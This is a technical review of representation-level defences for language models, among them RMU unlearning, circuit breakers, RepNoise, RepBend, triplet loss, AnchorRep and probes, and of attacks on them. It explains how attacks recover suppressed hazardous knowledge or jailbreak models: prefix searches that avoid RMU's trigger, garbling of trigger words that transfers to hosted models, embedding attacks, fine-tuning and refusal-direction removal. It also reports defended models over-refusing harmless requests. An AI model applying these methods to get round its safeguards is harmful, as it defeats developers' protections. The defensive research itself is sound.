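Łucki and colleagues also looked at when the noise appears. They took a WMDP question about what might happen if a virulence factor passed from one microbe to another, and compared the hidden states of its tokens with one another at the last layer that RMU trains. The states of the first 22 tokens differed from each other about as much as expected. From the 23rd token, "vir" (the start of "virulence"), nearly all the states had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with one another, except for a few formatting tokens at the end. The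 original model showed no such change.

RMU therefore seems to work like a switch that turns on when something in the text identifies it as hazardous, adding noise to that token and the ones that follow. The training objective roughly encourages this. It pushes the states of every token in a hazardous text towards the target, but the first few words of such a text often look like the start of a harmless one, which the retain loss protects. The detailed evidence comes from a single question, although a plot of many more tokens also showed hazardous and harmless states as two almost separate groups.

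The switch responds more to particular words than to the user's intent. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing one's hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and was writing nonsense a sentence later. Łucki and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which a mildly suspicious word triggers some noise, the answer then contains more suspicious words, and those trigger more noise. A user with an innocent question would get an answer that starts well and turns into nonsense, much like the answers an attacker gets from a model trained with circuit breakers.

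This behaviour also explains why RMU had looked strong against GCG. GCG relies on the model continuing from a chosen opening, which a model with noisy hidden states can't do. When Łucki and colleagues supplied the beginnings of correct answers, some of them long, the RMU model still continued with gibberish. They warn that standard GCG tends to fail against any method that adds noise, so its failure is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

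To succeed, an attack has to stop the switch from flipping. The researchers changed GCG to search for a prefix to the question that produces hidden states like the original model's, instead of a particular opening to the answer. They optimised the prefix on just six questions, and it raised accuracy on the whole biology test to 53.9%. Confirm Labs used a similar idea against circuit breakers.

They also tried disguising the questions with stray characters. Scattering the characters at random made no real difference, but when they broke up only the words that triggered the noise, the RMU model scored within 2.2 points of the original model on the same garbled questions. The altered questions also raised the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral, a larger model, although the researchers had found them using only Zephyr-7B. An attacker could therefore prepare such text on an open model and use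 it on a hosted one.

In the discussion under Arditi and Chughtai's post, one of RMU's developers wondered whether the method counts as unlearning and thought "circuit breaking" might be a better description. Someone replied that refusal works like a classifier in front of a model, which an attacker can evade, while unlearning and circuit breaking interfere with the ability itself. The switch makes this distinction hard to maintain for RMU, which also has to detect hazardous text before it does anything. An attacker who prevents that detection finds most of the ability intact.

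### What speaks for RMU

RMU did well on one test. A model's answer often forms before its last layer, and an attacker can try to read it early by multiplying a middle layer's hidden state by the matrix that normally turns the final state into token scores. In the original Zephyr-7B, this works from about layer 19. In the RMU model, accuracy was close to guessing even at the best layer, at 31.8%. Refusal training protected the answers much less, with accuracy of 48.2% in the paper's results table and 56% in its text.

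This fits the other results if one distinguishes the hidden states from the weights. RMU adds its noise by layer 7, long before the answer normally appears. The later layers receive useless input and never retrieve the answer, so it is missing from the hidden states although the weights still hold it. Probing the hidden states of a running model therefore tests how well RMU blocks retrieval, not whether the weights still hold the answer. The same is true of the probes that RMU's developers reported in its favour.

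RMU also holds up fairly well against attackers who can only write ordinary prompts. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight unlearning methods on three model families and found RMU among the robust ones. With ELM, a rival method, padding the question with Hindi text was enough to recover the knowledge at 57.3% accuracy. Łucki and colleagues also failed to break RMU with paraphrases, less common languages or harmful examples in the prompt. RMU's developers designed it for companies that keep their weights private, so these results are closer to its intended use than attacks that alter the model.

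Recovering a model's accuracy also does not always give an attacker a useful assistant. WMDP scores only which of the four answer letters has the highest probability, so a model can score well while writing only gibberish. Łucki and colleagues tried 24 different prefixes on the RMU model and used the original model to measure how natural its answers were. Up to about 40% accuracy, prefixes that gave higher accuracy also tended to give more natural text. Above that, the prefixes with the highest accuracy did not give the most natural text. Some prefixes produced fluent, confident answers that were often wrong.

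An automatic judge could easily count a fluent wrong answer as a successful attack, or dismiss a garbled answer from a model that could still pick the right option on a multiple-choice test. This problem is probably smaller for fine-tuning and for removing directions, which left the model's general knowledge intact and, in Arditi and Chughtai's examples, restored normal sentences. But a multiple-choice test still can't show that such a model would give correct instructions over several pages.

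### How far this carries over to circuit breakers

Łucki and colleagues did not attack circuit breakers. They call the method's orthogonal target "more promising" than RMU's random noise, but only as a suggestion for future work.

There is good reason to expect rerouting to resist the removal of directions. RMU pushes every hazardous state towards the same vector, so an attacker can find that vector by averaging the shifts. Rerouting only requires each state to end up at right angles to its own original position, so different states can move in different directions. Suppose the states of two tokens both start at (3, 4), and training moves one by (−40, 30) and the other by (40, −30). Both shifts are at right angles to the original state, but they average to (0, 0), which leaves the attacker no direction to remove. The shifts in real models may well be less varied, since their adapters can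 only write to a limited number of directions.

The experiments described earlier are consistent with this reasoning. Circuit breakers stopped most attacks that pushed Llama-3's hidden states along a refusal direction, and a fixed change to the hidden states recovered nothing from password-locked models once the lock included rerouting.

However, making the block harder to subtract doesn't remove the knowledge from the model. Tampering restored most of the biology knowledge that Che and colleagues had suppressed in Llama-3 with rerouting. Rerouting seems to hide knowledge better than RMU does from an attacker who makes one fixed change to the hidden states, but not from one who can optimise embeddings or retrain the weights.

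This doesn't refute Zou and colleagues, who never claimed to erase knowledge. If users can reach a model only through an interface, a block they can't get around works as well as removing the knowledge. The effort needed to undo the block matters a great deal for an open-weight model.

### Circuit breakers under fine-tuning

*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, provides the broadest evidence on circuit breakers. It compares the circuit breaker model with four other defended versions of Llama-3, but does not include RepNoise or RMU.

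The benchmark assumes an attacker who wants a model that is both harmful and competent. For each fine-tuning attack, the researchers tried different settings, discarded any that lowered the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful of the rest. Without this rule, the results could be misleading. When the researchers maximised harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score from 59% to 18%, which would leave an attacker with a compliant but far less competent model.

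None of the 21 models withstood every attack, and each model's worst result was above 0.74 on the StrongREJECT scale from 0 to 1. After malicious fine-tuning, the circuit breaker model refused about as rarely as ordinary Llama-3, which refused roughly one harmful request in ten. Hossain and colleagues conclude that any protection it offers against tampering does not come from refusing more often. The most effective attack was usually fine-tuning on harmful examples that all contained a jailbreak phrase.

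TAR, a defence that simulates fine-tuning attacks during its own training, did somewhat better. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 and raised the refusal rate after malicious fine-tuning to 38%. But it had already cut the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Part of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but more lenient grading raised the score only to 24%. This loss of capability may explain some of TAR's advantage, since a less capable model is also harder to misuse.

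The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three models, and again none of the 21 defended versions held up without a large loss of ability. Results were better against a deliberately weak attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. After careful tuning, a defence called Booster kept the score on Qwen3-8B at 0.07, compared with 0.56 at its default settings. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can limit what customers upload. It doesn't help with open weights, because the attacker decides how long to train and on what data.

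Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of training steps, but that when other people attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only a few hundred steps.

### RepNoise and its relatives

RepNoise was built to resist fine-tuning, but it has had surprisingly little outside testing. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main independent test, a study by Xiangyu Qi and others. The study repeated fine-tuning attacks on RepNoise and TAR with small changes, such as a different random seed, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or training program. These changes were enough to overturn conclusions from the original papers. This is not very surprising for RepNoise, since the results in its own paper depended heavily on the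 seed.

Zloczower and colleagues asked what happens if a defence passes such checks but the attacker keeps going. They sorted 15 defences by how each accounts for the attacker. Some keep the model safe under small changes to its weights or hidden states. Others simulate a short attack during training, or tie harmful ability to ordinary ability so that gaining one damages the other. RepNoise is one of a few that try to remove useful information from the hidden states on harmful text.

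All of these defenses protect the model as it is at release, or a short distance from there. An attacker can take as many training steps as they like, and each step moves the weights a little further from the point the developer prepared for. The developer can't respond with more training, because the attacker starts after the weights are published.

To test this argument, the researchers applied six of the defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models, and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points in each run.

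All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at the start, with an average rise of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. The smallest rise was only 0.022, so a comparison with undefended models is more informative than the count. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, three passes through the data erased almost all the benefit of every defence. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

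The attack could also succeed without making the model less capable. When Llama-2 was protected by a defence called Vaccine, the attack raised its harmfulness score from 0.013 to 0.393, while its average on four ability tests rose from 45.1% to 53.7%. In other runs, the model did lose ability. Zephyr-7B with CTRAP, a defence meant to make a model collapse under harmful training, became as harmful as the Llama-3.1 models, but its ability score fell by 7 points.

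Zephyr-7B with the defence VAA was the one combination that held, never scoring above 0.069 at any learning rate. However, its ability score before the attack was only 42.5%, compared with 66.4% for the undefended model. Like TAR in *TamperBench*, it is robust but loses more ability than most developers would accept. Zloczower and colleagues also point out that three passes is a short attack, and that a longer one might break the defence.

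None of the six defences comes from RepNoise's group, so erosion of RepNoise is predicted, not measured. The prediction is reasonable because, in the original RepNoise tests, a second pass through the harmful examples was enough to defeat the defence at a high learning rate. The six-defence experiment also used only one dataset and one seed per run. Each pass repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh examples would work faster.

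Li, Liu and colleagues are similarly cautious in their May 2026 survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, which lists several limits of RepNoise. Two of them, its sensitivity to the attacker's choice of data and to the learning rate, were clear from the original paper. The survey adds that training at every layer takes considerably more computing power than lighter defences such as Vaccine, and that pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question are expensive to collect.

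The survey also mentions an attack that was not covered by RepNoise's original tests, which all fine-tuned the model on examples of harmful answers. Rosati, RepNoise's lead author, later worked with others on attacks that use reinforcement learning from human feedback with the preferences reversed, so that training rewards harmful answers. According to the survey, existing defences have severe difficulty with these attacks.

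The survey overstates the evidence when it describes RepNoise as eliminating the information that a harmful task needs. Besides the probe results, the original paper included something close to a test with unrelated data, in which training on ordinary instructions left the defended model more harmful than the undefended one. Those instructions can't have taught the model much about crime or weapons, so it probably still had at least some of the information that RepNoise was supposed to eliminate.

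## Redesigned training objectives, 2025 to 2026

Attacks on RMU and circuit breakers exposed faults in both methods, and since 2025 researchers have changed the training losses to fix them. Most of the new methods still use one loss to move the hidden states on harmful text and another to keep them close to their original values on ordinary text, but they differ in where they move the harmful states.

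### Harmless questions that contain a forgotten term

A single word can make an RMU model fail on a harmless question. Dang, Hoang and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) by replacing one wrong answer in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a common term in RMU's harmful set. The original model's accuracy rose slightly, from 58.4% to 59.8%, presumably because a virus is an implausible answer to most of the questions. The RMU model's accuracy fell from 56.8% to 47.3%.

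Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. RMU's training links certain words to a random vector, so those words disrupt the model wherever they appear. This is similar to the switch that Łucki and colleagues found. Methods that train on a model's output were even more fragile. Six of them lost an average of 43% of the original accuracy, compared with 23% for RMU and two close variants.

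Their remedy, Random Noise Augmentation, leaves the forget loss alone and adds random noise δ to the target in the retain loss:

L_retain = average over tokens of ‖h_updated − (h_frozen + δ)‖²

On average, the noise adds only a constant to this loss. Suppose a state is off by 0.5 in one dimension and δ is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1. The squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, which average 0.26, or 0.01 more than the 0.25 without noise. The noise therefore doesn't change the best position for the state. Any benefit has to come from the noise in individual training steps, which may favour weights less sensitive to small disturbances.

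The noise raised the RMU model's accuracy on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3%. It raised the accuracy of Adaptive RMU, a variant that scales the target to the length of the original state, from 43.3% to 56.6%. Accuracy on hazardous questions rose by less than two percentage points in both cases.

The paper's theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. It estimates the probability that the noise cancels the effect of a forgotten term, and that probability cannot exceed one half. If the term and the training noise disturb the states equally, and the term doesn't make the model more sensitive, the formula gives about 35%. The proof also assumes that the finished model's states are noisy, although training adds noise only to the frozen model's states.

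The method is meant for accidents rather than attacks, but Dang and colleagues also repeated several of the recovery attacks that Łucki and colleagues had used. Models trained with noise relearned hazardous knowledge faster than ordinary unlearned models. Retraining on computer security texts alone also restored knowledge of biology, which fits the idea that one block covers both subjects.

### Harmful and ordinary text from the same field

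RMU works best when the retain set is very different from the harmful set, which is why its developers used Wikipedia articles. In *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried retain sets from the same fields as the harmful texts. About 21% of single words overlapped between the two sets in biology and 28% in computer security. With these retain sets, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.7% to only 48.5%, compared with 28.8% when the retain set was Wikipedia.

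Their method, SRMU, gives each dimension of the hidden state its own target. It averages the states over harmful texts and over ordinary ones, and gives more weight to dimensions where the harmful average is relatively high. In the best version, the weight is ln(1 + harmful average / ordinary average), divided by the largest such weight. If two dimensions average 4 and 1 on harmful text and both average 1 on ordinary text, the weights are ln 5 = 1.61 and ln 2 = 0.69, or 1 and 0.43 after the division. SRMU multiplies each weight by a random sign and a scale c. With c = 10 and the signs − and +, the target is (−10, 4.3). The loss is

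L_forget = average over tokens of ‖h_updated − target‖²

Chen and colleagues describe this as disturbing only selected dimensions, but the loss covers all of them. A dimension with a weight near zero has a target near zero, so training pulls it towards zero instead of leaving it unchanged. This may do little harm, since a version whose target was zero in every dimension barely changed the model's scores.

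With retain sets from the same fields, SRMU lowered accuracy to 38.3% in biology and 37.1% in computer security, compared with 48.5% and 41.1% for RMU. The two models scored about the same on MMLU. SRMU did clearly better here, though its accuracy was still well above the 25% expected from guessing. With Wikipedia as the retain set, the two methods were within about a point of each other on average.

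The paper tests no attacks. Its pseudocode uses a single target for all harmful states, as RMU does, so an attacker could probably estimate the shift and remove it, as with RMU.

### Making hidden states independent of the next word

RMU draws all harmful states towards one point, which is more than forgetting requires. To stop a model from reciting a text, it is enough that its hidden states no longer reveal which word comes next. PINT, which Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026) introduce in *Forget What Comes Next*, trains for this directly. At the final layer, it minimises a measure of statistical dependence called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion:

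HSIC = (1/m²) × tr(K H L H)

Here m is the number of tokens to forget. The matrix K holds the similarity between each pair of hidden states, and L has a 1 for each pair with the same next token and a 0 for all others. H subtracts the averages, and tr adds up the diagonal of the result.

Suppose the next token is "florist" at two positions and "doctor" at two others. The formula then reduces to a quarter of the difference between two averages. One is the average similarity between states with the same next token, counting each state's similarity to itself, and the other is the average similarity between states with different next tokens. If identical states have a similarity of 1 and distant ones 0, three arrangements give:

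- **Florist states at one point, doctor states at another:** (1 − 0) / 4 = 0.25
- **All four states at the same point:** (1 − 1) / 4 = 0
- **One florist state and one doctor state at each of two points:** (0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0

RMU aims for the second arrangement. PINT also allows the third, in which the states still differ but the differences carry no information about the next word.

Shkabrii and colleagues prove that RMU's loss puts an upper limit on PINT's:

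HSIC ≤ s² × p × (average squared distance from RMU's target)

The number s limits how fast the similarity measure can change as states move, and p is the share of the most common next token. If all the states are close to RMU's target, they are also close to one another, so every pair is about equally similar and the two averages nearly match. With s = 1, p = 0.5 and an average squared distance of 0.1, HSIC is at most 0.05.

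The converse of the proposition is false. In the third arrangement, HSIC is zero, but RMU's loss can be arbitrarily large because the two points can be far apart. The proposition also concerns RMU's loss at the final layer, whereas RMU normally acts on an early one, so it doesn't prove that an ordinary RMU model has forgotten anything.

A second theorem connects HSIC to memorization. It shows that the model's accuracy at predicting the next forgotten token can exceed that of guessing by at most the square root of HSIC times a factor that depends on the model. That factor could grow during training and cancel the benefit, but it didn't in tests on models with up to 7 billion weights.

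PINT's practical advantage is clearest when a model must unlearn one fact about a person and retain another. Shkabrii and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the occupations and university majors of 1,024 fictitious people, then used PINT and RMU to make it unlearn 256 of the occupations. Both methods brought accuracy on those occupations close to chance. Accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19% with RMU, even with tuned settings, but only to 97% with PINT.

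PINT also works on a large model, Llama-3-70B, where it lowered accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 53.0% to 27.6% and MMLU accuracy by 0.2 points. Across eight benchmarks, PINT had the best average trade-off between forgetting and general ability, scoring 0.95 out of 1, while six rival methods scored at most 0.90. The comparison seems fair, since the researchers tried about 2,400 settings in total.

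Linear probes were trained on ordinary text to predict the next token from each layer's hidden states, then applied to text the models had been trained to forget, to check whether information about it remained. Even at the layer where they worked best, the probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. But RMU had also done well against probes, so this result is weak evidence that PINT would resist an attacker who can retrain the model.

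### The choice of target vector

RMU's developers found that a random target worked as well as a meaningful one, so the direction seemed not to matter. It does matter for other behaviour, as Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond forgetting*. They replaced the random vector with a unit vector w that stands for a concept such as truthfulness. To find w, they trained a probe to separate hidden states on true answers from those on false ones. One version of their loss adds the concept to the harmful states, and the other removes it:

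L_add = ‖h_updated − (h_frozen + c·w)‖²

L_remove = ‖h_updated − (h_frozen − c·(h_frozen · w)·w)‖²

Both versions also have RMU's usual retain loss. The harmful texts are still the WMDP texts on biology and computer security, which are unrelated to truthfulness in general.

Adding the truthfulness vector lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP from 54.4% to 28.2%, about as much as adding a random vector did. But the truthfulness vector also raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9%, while a random vector left it at 38.4%. Removing the truthfulness direction lowered TruthfulQA accuracy to 26.1%.

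The effect on refusals was far larger. After training with a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused all the harmless instructions in the test, up from 3.8%. Its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points, so someone who tested only hazardous and general knowledge would have considered the training a success. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer could therefore publish a model as safer because it had unlearned hazardous biology, even though it would comply with almost any other harmful request.

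These side effects spread beyond the harmful set because the retain set consists of Wikipedia articles, which contain few instructions. A retain set with ordinary requests and refusals, like the one used for circuit breakers, might limit the damage.

Dang and colleagues also tested a random target that changes at every training step. It left WMDP accuracy at 53.1%. The hidden states kept a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the originals, compared with 0.11 when the target was fixed. This supports the explanation that zero-centred targets failed in the circuit breaker experiments because the pulls from successive training steps cancelled out.

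They present their two losses as tools for studying target vectors, not as stronger defences, and acknowledge that the training may only mask the hazardous knowledge.

### Representation Bending

Representation Bending, or RepBend, the method of Yousefpour and colleagues, keeps pushing harmful states where circuit breakers would stop at a right angle, and it also gives them a common direction. Its loss has four terms:

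L = ½·‖shift on safe text‖ − α·‖shift on harmful text‖ − β·(average cosine similarity) + γ·KL

A shift is the difference between the trained and the original hidden states. The first term keeps states on safe text in place, and the second rewards moving states on harmful text as far as possible. The third makes the states on harmful requests point the same way whether a harmful answer or a refusal follows. This draws harmful answers towards refusals. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text have changed.

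The second term has no lower limit. Moving a harmful state from a distance of 10 to 20 lowers the loss as much as moving it from 0 to 10, so training has no natural end. Simko and colleagues point out that this requires careful stopping rules, and Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to how the terms are weighted.

In tests by RepBend's developers, the method lowered average attack success over eight attacks on Llama-3 to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for the circuit breaker model they trained. The embedding attack succeeded 3.3% of the time against RepBend and 41.7% against the circuit breaker model. But when Simko and colleagues ran the embedding attack on the released RepBend model with six different settings and kept the best result for each request, it succeeded on 73% of requests. Both evaluations used HarmBench's judge. Individual settings gave success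 rates between 2% and 37%, so a poorly chosen one could easily have produced the original 3.3%.

They also found more damage to ordinary use, with the released model scoring 49% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 75% for the original Llama-3. Yousefpour and colleagues report that fine-tuning on unsafe data brings the harmful content back, as it does with RMU.

### The triplet loss

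The method of Simko and colleagues comes from contrastive learning, which trains a network to place similar inputs close together and different ones far apart. Their loss for a harmful text compares two distances:

L_harmful = max(0, d(new state, harmful mean) − d(new state, original state) + m)

The harmful mean is the average of the trained model's harmful states in the current batch. The loss is zero once a state is closer to this mean than to its original position by at least the margin m. It is called a triplet loss because it involves three points.

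Suppose a batch has two harmful states, (3, 4) and (9, −4), so the mean is (6, 0). Let d be Euclidean distance and m = 2.

| Position of the first state | Distance to mean | Distance to original | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), before training | 5 | 0 | 5 − 0 + 2 = 7 |
| (4.5, 2), halfway | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 − 2.5 + 2 = 2 |
| (5.4, 0.8) | 1 | 4 | 1 − 4 + 2 = −1, so 0 |

If the second state moves the same way from the other side, the mean doesn't change. Both states end up in a small cluster, which gives the later layers less information about the text. Unlike in RepBend, the push stops once the loss reaches zero.

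A matching loss for ordinary text keeps each state close to its original position and away from the harmful mean:

L_ordinary = max(0, d(original state, new state) − d(new state, harmful mean) + m)

If both distances are Euclidean, moving an ordinary state can't lower this loss. If the state moves one unit directly away from the harmful mean, both distances grow by 1 and the changes cancel. Lowering the loss therefore requires moving the harmful cluster, which is what a developer would want. The rest of the objective is a KL term on harmless text.

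Simko and colleagues tested the defence on Llama-3 with three attacks. The first, ordinary GCG, succeeded on less than 3% of requests to every defended model, so the table omits it. The second was the embedding attack, run with six settings. The third, REINFORCE-GCG, searches for real tokens and scores whole answers, so an agreeable opening alone is not enough. The table's last row adds a form of latent adversarial training.

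| Attack success (%) | Embedding, HarmBench judge | Embedding, StrongREJECT judge | REINFORCE-GCG, HarmBench judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 90.2 | 29.3 | 13.8 |
| RepBend | 73.2 | 39.0 | 11.3 |
| Triplet | 65.9 | 12.2 | 0.0 |
| Triplet, latent attacks added | 75.6 | 4.9 | 3.8 |

The paper's introduction reports that the success rate of embedding attacks fell from 29% to 5% and that of REINFORCE-GCG from 14% to 0%. Both reductions are real, but they come from different models and different judges. By HarmBench's judge, the embedding attack still succeeded on at least about two thirds of requests. That judge is prone to error when a response opens harmfully, so the lower figures are probably closer to the truth. The triplet loss therefore improves on circuit breakers under the embedding attack, though the test covered only 41 requests.

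Llama-3 lost little general ability, scoring 74.3% on school mathematics after training, compared with 75.4% before. The main tests did not cover over-refusal, and later results for over-refusal were much worse.

### Attacks that carry over from other models

Wertheizer and colleagues designed the AnchorRep defence to stop prompts that attackers optimise on one model and then try on another. They assume that these transferred attacks work because different models arrange their hidden states in similar ways, so they train a model to arrange its states differently.

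AnchorRep compares two models using centered kernel alignment (CKA). CKA applies HSIC, the measure in PINT, to the states of two models on the same prompts, and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. It compares patterns of similarity instead of the states themselves. CKA is high when prompts that have similar states in one model also have similar states in the other, even if the models use entirely different directions or have states of different sizes.

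Training to lower centered kernel alignment (CKA) removes a loophole in circuit breakers. Rotating every harmful state by 90 degrees brings the rerouting loss to zero, but it preserves all the relations between the states, so CKA would not change. To lower CKA, training has to rearrange the states relative to one another.

The full loss combines CKA with four other terms:

L = γ·CKA + α·L_refusal + β·L_stay + ε·KL + δ·L_answer

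The centered kernel alignment (CKA) term compares the defended model's hidden states with those of the anchor, a frozen model from another family. The refusal term turns harmful states towards a direction linked to refusal. The third term keeps all states close to their original values, with five times as much weight on harmless prompts. The KL divergence term preserves the output on harmless prompts. The last term teaches refusals directly and is used for models with weak refusal training. Training uses only 30 harmful prompts and takes 15 to 30 minutes.

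Wertheizer and colleagues collected 2,000 GCG prompts, 100 from each of 20 models, and compared five defences. The triplet loss is Simko and colleagues' method.

| Defence | Llama-3: transfer success (%) | Llama-3: garbled harmless answers (%) | Mistral: transfer success (%) | Mistral: garbled harmless answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0 | 77.1 | 1.0 | 22.1 |
| RMU | 1.0 | 0.1 | 33.9 | 0.4 |
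| RepBend | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
| Triplet loss | 0.1 | 28.4 | 1.8 | 33.6 |
| AnchorRep | 1.1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |

On Mistral, transferred attacks succeeded 36% of the time against the undefended model, and only AnchorRep stopped nearly all of them without garbling any harmless answers. The Mistral triplet model also lost 32 points on MMLU. On Llama-3, RMU did about as well as AnchorRep, but it didn't meet the paper's definition of success because it garbled 0.1% of harmless answers and the definition allows none.

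The explanation for AnchorRep's success is less convincing. When the researchers removed the CKA term on Mistral, no attacks succeeded, but refusals of harmless prompts rose by 32 points. The other terms were evidently enough to stop the attacks, and CKA mainly helped to prevent over-refusal. The evidence that motivated the method is also mixed. Higher CKA went with more successful attack transfer within a family of models (a rank correlation of 0.91), but the correlation was −0.34 for transfer between families, which the defence is supposed to stop.

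AnchorRep was tested against attacks optimised directly against it. Across 25 combinations of five kinds of attack and five models, the defence lowered the attack success rate in 21 and raised it in none. On Mistral, GCG's success rate fell by 36 percentage points and the embedding attack's by 42. But on the two 14-billion-parameter models, the embedding attack still succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time. TAP, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-3, compared with 50% without the defence.

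The defended model sometimes wrote fluently on the subject without refusing but gave no usable content, for example by describing an invented device. Wertheizer and colleagues call this "hollow compliance." They checked apparent jailbreaks by hand and did not count such answers as successes. That seems reasonable, but it makes the results depend on how well they could tell useless answers from useful ones.

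### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training also works on hidden states, but it doesn't try to make them useless. During training, an attacker inside the model looks for a small disturbance δ that would make it give a harmful answer. The model then learns to give a safe answer despite the disturbance:

minimise over the weights: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of L(safe answer, given h + δ)

L is the ordinary training loss on the safe answer, and r limits the size of the disturbance. If a harmful request has the state (3, 4) and r = 1, the attacker may use any state within a distance of 1, such as (3.6, 3.2). It picks the one that makes a refusal least likely, and the model learns to refuse from that state. As the model improves, the attacker must find new disturbances.

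Corruption training changes the harmful states and relies on later layers failing to use them. Latent adversarial training prepares the later layers to behave well when they receive wrong states, so the model should refuse instead of producing nonsense. Its attacker searches for the worst disturbance it can find, whereas Random Noise Augmentation adds random noise on ordinary text. This search makes it closer to the kind of training that Nasr and colleagues consider robust.

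The two approaches can also work together. Simko and colleagues used the idea from a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others to find better harmful examples for their triplet loss. Circuit breakers imitate a jailbroken model's states by leaving out the request. Simko and colleagues instead insert a small network between two randomly chosen neighbouring layers and train it to make the model produce harmful answers. They apply the triplet loss to the resulting states and retrain the small network periodically as the defence improves.

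Adding these latent attacks had mixed results. By the StrongREJECT judge, the embedding attack succeeded on 2 of 41 requests, down from 5. By HarmBench's judge, it succeeded on 31, up from 27, and REINFORCE-GCG succeeded on 3 of 80, up from none. Such small differences could be due to chance. The combined method also needs up to 12 hours on an H200 GPU, while circuit breakers took 20 minutes on an older GPU.

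## Detecting harmful hidden states instead of corrupting them

A developer who can recognise a harmful hidden state can stop the model's answer instead of training the model to corrupt the state. Small classifiers can identify such states with over 99% accuracy when nobody is trying to hide them, even in models without circuit breakers.

### Reading one token at a time

A linear probe computes a score z = w · h + b for a hidden state h and converts it into a probability of harm with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Suppose w = (1, −1) and b = 0. The state (4, 1) has a score of 3, which gives a 95% probability, and the state (1, 3) has a score of −2, which gives 12%. Training adjusts only w and b, which total 4,097 numbers for Llama-3, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

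Zou and colleagues trained linear probes on the same harmful and retain sets as their circuit breakers, using the hidden states of every token in the answers. They took these states from layer 16 of Mistral-7B and the last layer of Llama-3. They also trained small neural networks as probes, which can separate states that linear probes cannot. While the model writes, the probe scores each new token. If any score exceeds a threshold, the software stops the answer and shows a refusal.

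Checking every token increases the chance of catching a harmful answer, but also of raising a false alarm. If a probe wrongly flagged one harmless token in 10,000, and these errors were independent, it would stop about 5% of harmless 500-token answers. Zou and colleagues therefore chose thresholds at which the probes refused about as many WildChat requests as the circuit breaker models did.

### Probes compared with rerouting

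The table shows refusals of harmless WildChat requests, followed by attack success rates, all in percent. The average covers plain requests, GCG, the embedding attack, handwritten jailbreaks and TAP.

| Model and defence | WildChat refusals | Plain requests | GCG | Embedding attack | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.0 | 57.8 | 88.7 | 92.1 | 80.6 |
| Mistral-7B + linear probe | 3.6 | 16.6 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.0 |
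| Mistral-7B + neural probe | 3.6 | 12.5 | 14.6 | 13.0 | 14.3 |
| Mistral-7B + rerouting | 3.4 | 4.9 | 11.2 | 15.7 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3 | 2.2 | 12.4 | 44.5 | 80.4 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3 + linear probe | 6.2 | 6.6 | 11.6 | 16.8 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3 + neural probe | 6.2 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 12.2 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3 + rerouting | 6.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 9.6 | 3.1 |

Rerouting had the lowest average attack success rate on both models. On Llama-3, it let through less than half as many attacks as the neural probe. The gap was smaller on Mistral-7B, where the neural probe did better than rerouting against the embedding attack and handwritten jailbreaks. The linear probe's reported average of 19.0% on Mistral-7B seems wrong, because the five separate rates in the paper average 17.2%.

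The test was easier for the probes because the attackers did not know about them, whereas GCG and the embedding attack optimised their inputs directly against the rerouted models. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this and add that attackers can generally evade probes, much as they evade text filters. Rerouting's lead might therefore have been larger if the attacks had also targeted the probes. But the embedding attack was also weak, and both defences would probably have done worse against a stronger version.

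The comparison also matches refusals on WildChat but leaves out OR-Bench, where the released circuit breaker model refused far more often. Without OR-Bench results for the probes, we can't tell which defence would bother ordinary users more.

Conversations that turn harmful gradually are a problem for both approaches. Bullwinkel and colleagues studied them using probes, which also usually failed when the conversation looked innocent. A probe trained only on single exchanges would presumably miss many of the answers that circuit breakers miss.

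### Updates, messages and removal

A provider that runs a model on its own machines will usually find a probe easier to manage than corruption training. If customers complain about refusals, the provider can raise the probe's threshold immediately, or retrain the probe on better examples without touching the language model. It could also set a more lenient threshold for a vetted biology laboratory than for the public. Corruption training has no such threshold, so a developer has to choose new data or settings, train again and check the whole model for damage.

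The probe can also trigger a clear notice that the system has blocked the answer, whereas circuit breakers may leave the user with unexplained nonsense.

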